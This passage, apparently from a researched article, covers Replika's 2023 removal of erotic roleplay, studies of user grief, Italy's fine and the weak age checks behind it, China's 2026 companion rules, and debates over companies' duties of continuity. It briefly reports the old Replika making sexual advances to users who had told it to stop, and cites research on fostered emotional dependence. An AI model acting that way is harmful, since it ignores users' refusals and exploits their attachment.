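Being able to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by almost 12 points, but mourning was still far higher than for an unchanged one. The same offer increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden difference.

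Participants who thought the companion was no longer the same one also mourned more. The option to revert seemed to make participants less likely to reach that conclusion. The researchers had predicted that it would instead soften the grief of those who had already reached it, so they changed their planned statistical model. They disclosed the change, but it means the explanation needs a new test. Participants also answered the questions about identity and mourning together, so one set of answers may have influenced the other.

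Participants in this experiment imagined a companion that rejected them altogether; none had actually lost erotic roleplay. The imagined rejection was harsher than the "PG-13 romance" Kuyda said she was aiming for, but close to what some users said the filters had done. A supplementary experiment came closer to the real event by asking people to imagine the removal of erotic roleplay. They judged this, like coldness, more disruptive to the companion's identity than the removal of its facial expressions.

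Even improvements could cause some mourning. In a further experiment with 302 companion users, the average mourning score was 13.88 for an unchanged companion and 21.42 for one that had become better at understanding emotional context. The average was 39.97 when the upgrade allowed the companion to be in love with more than 600 other users at once. Some of the grief that users attributed to the loss of erotic roleplay may therefore have come from Luka's new language model.

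The team also surveyed Replika users soon after the real update. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, users who perceived more identity discontinuity reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey's advantage is that it asked people about a change they had actually experienced. But it took place at the height of the protests, and the link could run the other way, since the most distressed users may have been the most likely to say their companion's identity had changed.

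### How the removal compares with other disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company altered or ended people's AI companions, and rates each case high or low on four risk factors. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay rates high on three because Luka took away something that supported the relationship, gave no adequate notice, and provided nothing to help users through the change. It rates low on the fourth, the vulnerability of the people affected, because the researchers reserved a high rating for groups that a company could identify beforehand, such as children. The "emotionally fragile" adults in the Garante's order would be hard to identify beforehand.

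For 19 of the cases, the researchers measured distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to account for background trends. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as a disruption began. The immediate increases in suicidal expression, loneliness and depression were larger when the company had removed or restricted part of what sustained the relationship.

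These results are pooled, so they don't measure what happened at Replika specifically. They probably also overstate the effect of an ordinary update, because changes that left the companion accessible were included only if users had visibly objected. This selection has less effect on the comparison between kinds of disruption, which supports the users who said that losing one feature could amount to losing the relationship.

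How a company makes the change also seems to matter. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss if they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end. Those most attached benefited most. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions also depend on how final the loss seems and how much control they think they have over it. All of these conditions were unfavourable for Replika users in February 2023.

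### Grief as evidence of value or of dependence

A chatbot clearly matters to someone who expects to mourn it almost as much as a pet, and that is a reason not to take it away lightly. De Freitas has some sympathy with this view. He told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and that the security and support it provides can make people more resilient. But he sees a risk that it also leaves them open to emotional harm from the company's actions.

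But people also suffer when they lose something they depend on, whether or not it was good for them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises research by Laestadius and colleagues on 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021, which found signs of such dependence among Replika users well before the removal. Some users felt that their Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after, and their dependence resembled that found in dysfunctional human relationships. A sudden change would devastate such users, but their distress would not show that the relationship had been helping them.

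The intensity of the grief does not show which view is right, because people mourn bad marriages as well as good ones. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and check, for example, whether those who left Replika after the removal were lonelier a year later. The studies of the removal did not do this.

Butterworth's story fits either view. Roleplay with Lily Rose gave him an outlet that he did not consider infidelity, and losing it left him grieving alone. But while trying to understand the change on internet forums, he met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot. They began to text and roleplay together, she as a wolf and he as a bear, and he said his experience with Replika had helped him connect with her.

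Users who benefit more from a companion chatbot may also be more vulnerable. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* summarises a 2026 study whose researchers stress that the effects depend heavily on context and that what feels good now may not help in the long run. *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on demand"), a Russian radio column by Kuletskaya (2026), describes research that combined more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika with a survey of 600 American users. The more caring and responsive the chatbot seemed, the higher people rated their well-being, but the more they worried that they could not control the relationship. That worry need not be a sign of unhealthy attachment, since the Replika users who feared in January 2023 that Luka would restrict romance turned out to be right.

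## The return for existing users and the decisions that followed, 2023 to 2026

### The switch back and its cut-off date

On Friday 24 March 2023, Kuyda announced on Facebook and Reddit that anyone who had signed up for Replika before 1 February could return to the older version of the app, which allowed erotic roleplay. She no longer cited safety. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), a Reuters story, quotes her as telling users that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful". She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer users would not get the option. Motherboard (2023) reported that Luka planned a separate romance app for them, with advice from relationship experts and psychologists.

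Travis Butterworth read the news on Reddit that night and switched the old version of Lily Rose back on at about three in the morning. He told Reuters that she was sexual again at once and that "it feels wonderful to have her back". But he now worried that the developers would forget her as an "obsolete model". The worry was reasonable, since Luka was moving everyone else to newer software.

On the Saturday, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This is weak support for her earlier claim that only a small minority was upset. The offer was a day old, and it covered anyone with an old enough account, presumably including people who had stopped using the app or had never paid for erotic roleplay. The share could have been much higher among users who had lost a feature they used.

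The restoration is hard to reconcile with Kuyda's claim in February that a safe service was impossible with unfiltered models. If erotic roleplay endangered adults, it endangered existing users at least as much as newcomers. A company could hold both positions if it decided that a feature was too risky to offer to new users, but that taking it from people who already relied on it would do more harm than leaving it in place. Doctors reason this way about some sedatives, which they would not start a patient on today but would not stop abruptly either. Kuyda's March post fits this reasoning, because she wrote about a loss and did not say that the old version had become safe.

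Luka's cutoff date did not exactly match either users' attachment to the app or the promises made to them. Most users met the filters some days into February. An adult who joined on 2 February could have bought a year's subscription because of Luka's advertisements and then lost the feature within the week, with no right to get it back. Someone who had opened a free account in 2019 and forgotten about it did qualify. Luka could have based eligibility on how people used the app if it wanted to protect attachment, or on who was paying when the filters arrived if it wanted to honour its promises. The date was easy to apply, though, and may simply mark the last accounts created on the old version. It also gave Luka a limit on sexual content that it could report to the Garante, as it did a week later.

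The cut-off seems to have been a compromise that roughly followed a principle. That principle justifies giving existing users their companions back, but it gives no reason for refusing an adult who joined a day too late. Luka could still refuse as a business decision, because it did not want to sell sexual content in Replika. It could not easily claim to be protecting that adult, because by July it was offering the same thing under another name. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) describes Blush, a spin-off brand for people who wanted a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. Blush is consistent with Kuyda's earlier argument on the podcast for keeping two kinds of user apart.

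Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that it had disabled sexually explicit content for new Replika users. It seems to have relaxed this restriction since. In an October 2025 interview, Rödder said to Kuyda that Replika restricted pornographic content only in the free version, and that people who wanted an intimate relationship just had to pay. "Yes, like with any big product," Kuyda answered. "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Neither mentioned when a user had to have joined, so a new subscriber can apparently have an intimate relationship with a Replika now, although the exchange doesn't establish how explicit the chatbot will be.

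### The Italian fine

In March 2023 and again in April, Luka asked the Garante to lift the order so that it could return to Italy. The authority sent Luka a long list of questions between the two requests. The Garante's 2025 decision summarises Luka's answers, dated 8 May. Luka cited its paywall and the age gate it claimed to have had in its mobile app, and pointed out that 17+ is the highest age rating Apple allows.

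After a hearing on 31 May, Luka offered a romantic but non-sexual version for Italy. On 22 June the Garante suspended its order, subject to the six conditions described earlier. Luka had until 28 July to meet the first four, and reported on 14 July that it had met all six.

The case continued after the suspension, and in February 2024 the Garante notified Luka of the infringements it alleged. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. On 10 April 2025 the authority found against the company on three grounds, judging each by the state of the service on 2 February 2023.

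- **No identified legal basis.** The privacy policy said that Luka processed data when this was necessary for the service, when users had consented, or when the law otherwise authorised it. It did not link any of these to a particular use of the data, and it gave no basis at all for using conversations to develop the language model.
- **Poor information for users.** The policy existed only in English. It did not say how long Luka kept data, and it could mislead people about transfers to the United States and about automated decisions.
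- **No age checks.** Luka had no means of keeping out the minors it barred on paper.

The public text of the decision omits the passages on the penalty. The Garante gave the amount, 5 million euros, in a press release on 19 May 2025. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists the same figure.

Ending erotic roleplay for adults would not have remedied any of these infringements, because the decision mentions sexually explicit replies only as something children might see. The findings also give the paywall no weight as a defence, which seems right because Vice's reporter had received sexual advances on the free tier with her chatbot set to "friend".

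The Garante also tested the age checks that Luka had added since 2023 and found them easy to defeat. A child who registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app. The 24-hour waiting period after a failed check did not work in a browser's private mode, where the same person could register with another email address, even an invented one. The software meant to detect minors from their conversations reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18. Users could flag inappropriate replies, but the Garante could not establish what happened to the flags. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the remaining problems with the privacy policy.

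Kuyda told Rödder in October 2025 that the matter "has been resolved" and had mainly concerned simple things such as an age gate. That account is too generous to Luka, because the Garante had found the age checks still deficient six months earlier, and it marks both the decision and the press release as subject to a pending appeal. No ruling on that appeal appears to be public as of late 2026.

A related case suggests that Luka has some chance against the Garante. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's 15-million-euro fine against OpenAI, which, like Luka's case, involved legal bases, transparency and age checks. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point with consequences for cross-border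 enforcement. Luka had also raised a cross-border objection, telling the Garante that it had staff in the Netherlands who helped decide how the company used data, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead regulator. The Garante rejected this because Luka named no Dutch company and produced no documents, while its own terms of service described a Delaware corporation in San Francisco. Unless Luka can supply that evidence, the OpenAI ruling may not help it much.

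The Garante has also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. It asked what kinds of personal data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data. The inquiry could matter more than the fine, because Replika learns from intimate conversations. The authority does not appear to have published a result.

### Kuyda's later views and her successor

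By July 2023 Kuyda was publicly defending romance with chatbots. She predicted that the stigma would fade as it had for online dating, and said that such relationships could be "a great stepping stone" to human ones. Kahn also reports her saying that intimacy is going to play a part in a close emotional relationship, and that "it's very hard to draw the line". She conceded a good deal by saying this, since she had tried to draw that line five months earlier. She still defended the removal, but now as necessary to make Replika both safe and commercially acceptable to most of its users. The business did not obviously suffer. The company claimed 500,000 paying subscribers that summer, twice the figure it had given Reuters in March, although it may have counted them differently.

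At the same event Kuyda said that Replika earned its money from subscriptions and so had no need to maximise engagement, meaning the time people spend in an app. She said it instead tracked wellbeing, through whether users reported feeling happier or less lonely, and nudged them to go out and meet people. She called it "really dangerous" for rivals to keep people chatting for as long as possible.

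The distinction is sensible, but subscriptions do not guarantee it. A user who cannot bear to lose a companion will renew whether or not it is good for them. Asking users whether they feel better after a chat also cannot identify those who do feel better each time but see fewer friends as the years pass.

In the October 2025 interview, Kuyda judged intimate use by whether it helped the user feel better. That test would have favoured keeping the feature in February 2023 for most of the adults who protested. She also said that only a small number of people used Replika for romance, whereas in 2023 she had estimated that about 40 percent wanted a romantic partner. She opposed making users show ID, partly because Luka would then have to store government documents alongside very sensitive conversations, and partly because most users were over 30. The storage risk is a serious objection, but having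 mostly older users does not protect the minors who do get in.

Kuyda stepped down as head of Replika early in 2025 to found a software company, Wabi, and remains an adviser. Her successor, Dmytro Klochko, described the company's current aim in a May 2026 statement titled *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*. He wrote that Replika now has more than 40 million users and that its single goal is to help them "flourish in real life", for instance by nudging them to contact a friend. The statement doesn't mention romance. Klochko says years of research show that Replika deepens human connection, but the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. When Rödder asked Kuyda about studies that had found negative effects, she answered, "Maybe they're partly right."

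### GPT-4o and China's companion rules

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, people attached to the old model's personality protested, and the company restored it for paying users. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, Kuyda said that changing the model for an existing user is more like replacing their partner than upgrading their phone. She said Replika's worst user revolts had come with the biggest jumps in the model, even when the new one was cleverer.

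Luka and OpenAI both abruptly changed their chatbots and then restored the old version for some users. But OpenAI was replacing a general assistant with a newer one, not withdrawing a type of conversation for users' safety. Luka offered the old version based on when users had joined, and OpenAI based on whether they paid. Payment is an even worse guide to attachment than joining date, and it excludes people who cannot afford a subscription.

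The Chinese case is closer to the argument about protection. On 10 April 2026, five state agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. From 15 July, the rules prohibited companies from inducing emotional dependence and from providing virtual partners or relatives to minors. They also required companies to give notice before ending a service, let users copy their data, and allow appeals. Before the rules took effect, several large companies restricted or retired the companions that users had created, while other services made adjustments and continued operating.

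*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how users reacted on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The researchers searched for posts from 10 April to 10 August and used a language model to pick out the relevant ones, which left 1,556. They then drew a random sample of 120, spread across the weeks before, during and after the shutdown. By the time they collected the discussions, 89 of those posts were still online, and they gathered these with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Two researchers coded part of the material independently and agreed closely.

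Users tried to save their companions by exporting chat histories and rebuilding them on other services or on their own computers, and they helped strangers do the same. Some felt that the companion had returned. Others found that it had the right name and memories but a different manner, and one described the move as losing a lover a second time. (The researchers paraphrased all the posts to protect the people who wrote them.) Saved records were not always enough to bring a companion back, just as keeping the avatar had not been enough for Replika users.

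Users also disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed the new rules. Others noted that comparable services were still running and suspected that companies were dropping an unprofitable product or pushing people towards a paid one. Replika users had made similar guesses about Luka in 2023, but these users could compare several companies. They reported that Doubao shut down companions without letting users export their conversations, while Qianwen allowed export and backup. If those accounts are accurate, the rules alone do not explain how badly Doubao's users fared.

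Many people in these discussions accepted some regulation. They asked for stronger protection for minors, freedom for adults to choose the kind of relationship they wanted, longer notice, and complete exports of their data. One said identity checks or reasonable charges would have been acceptable if established relationships could continue.

The study cannot show how common any of these views were or why the companies acted. Its evidence is weakest for the period after the shutdown, for which 14 of the 34 sampled posts had vanished. The case still resembles Italy's, because in both countries the specific rules about romantic or sexual content concerned minors, and adults lost companions or features anyway. The main differences are that China regulated emotional dependence directly, for adults too, and published its rules three months before they took effect. Users who moved to another Chinese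 service also remained under the same rules, whereas a Replika user in 2023 could try a competitor.

### Whether companies owe users continuity

Several recent papers argue that a company takes on duties when it builds something for people to become attached to. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) develops the argument through an imagined advisory firm that scripts everything its advisers do to win clients' trust, including how they build intimacy. Clients come to rely deeply on a particular adviser, but the firm can reassign that adviser or rewrite the script whenever it likes. Because the firm designed this reliance, it bears the obligations, even if the adviser is only following instructions. The same holds for a companion app, whatever the chatbot's own moral status.

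The paper's criticism goes further than that of most users in 2023. It argues that even an imaginary firm that gives notice of changes, pays fair compensation and honours every contract does wrong if it keeps encouraging users to rely on something it can take away. On this view, Luka would still have been at fault if it had offered refunds and a warning. The company sold engagement rings for avatars and let users set a chatbot as their spouse, which encouraged them to expect the relationship to last.

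*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that someone who stays with a companion after an undisclosed change is not choosing freely in the way they did at the start, because the company altered the terms after they had invested in the relationship. The paper also cites the rise in Replika posts that mentioned mental health, but the argument about consent does not depend on it.

The strongest objection to a duty of continuity is that it would also protect unhealthy dependence. The more a user relied on a companion, the stronger the company's duty to keep it unchanged would be, even if the reliance was damaging the user's life. The duty could also delay repairs. Replika's old version comforted Butterworth, but that generation of the app also made sexual advances to people who had told it to stop.

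Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose nearly the opposite design. They would present companions as temporary from the start, build in endings and actively encourage users to form human relationships. They admit that some people turn to a chatbot because human company feels out of reach, and these users may not find the relationships they are encouraged to seek. A planned ending may also override an adult's choice, just as Luka's filter did.

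A weaker duty would avoid much of the objection. Under it, the company could change a companion to remove a danger it could name, but would otherwise have to give notice and let existing users keep the old version for a time. *Alignment Is Not Enough* uses Replika as one of its cases, though it wrongly places the users' grief before the Italian ban. It proposes that companies assess how such changes would affect users' relationships before making them. For such an assessment, Luka would at least have had to write down, before February 2023, what it thought was unsafe and whom the removal would hurt.

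Keeping old versions running costs money, and a bankrupt company cannot do it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests insurance schemes to pay for the servers, or contracts that oblige a failing company to release its code. Released code would help only people with the equipment and skill to run it. When someone in the RedNote discussions recommended rebuilding a lost companion at home, another user replied that they did not own a computer.
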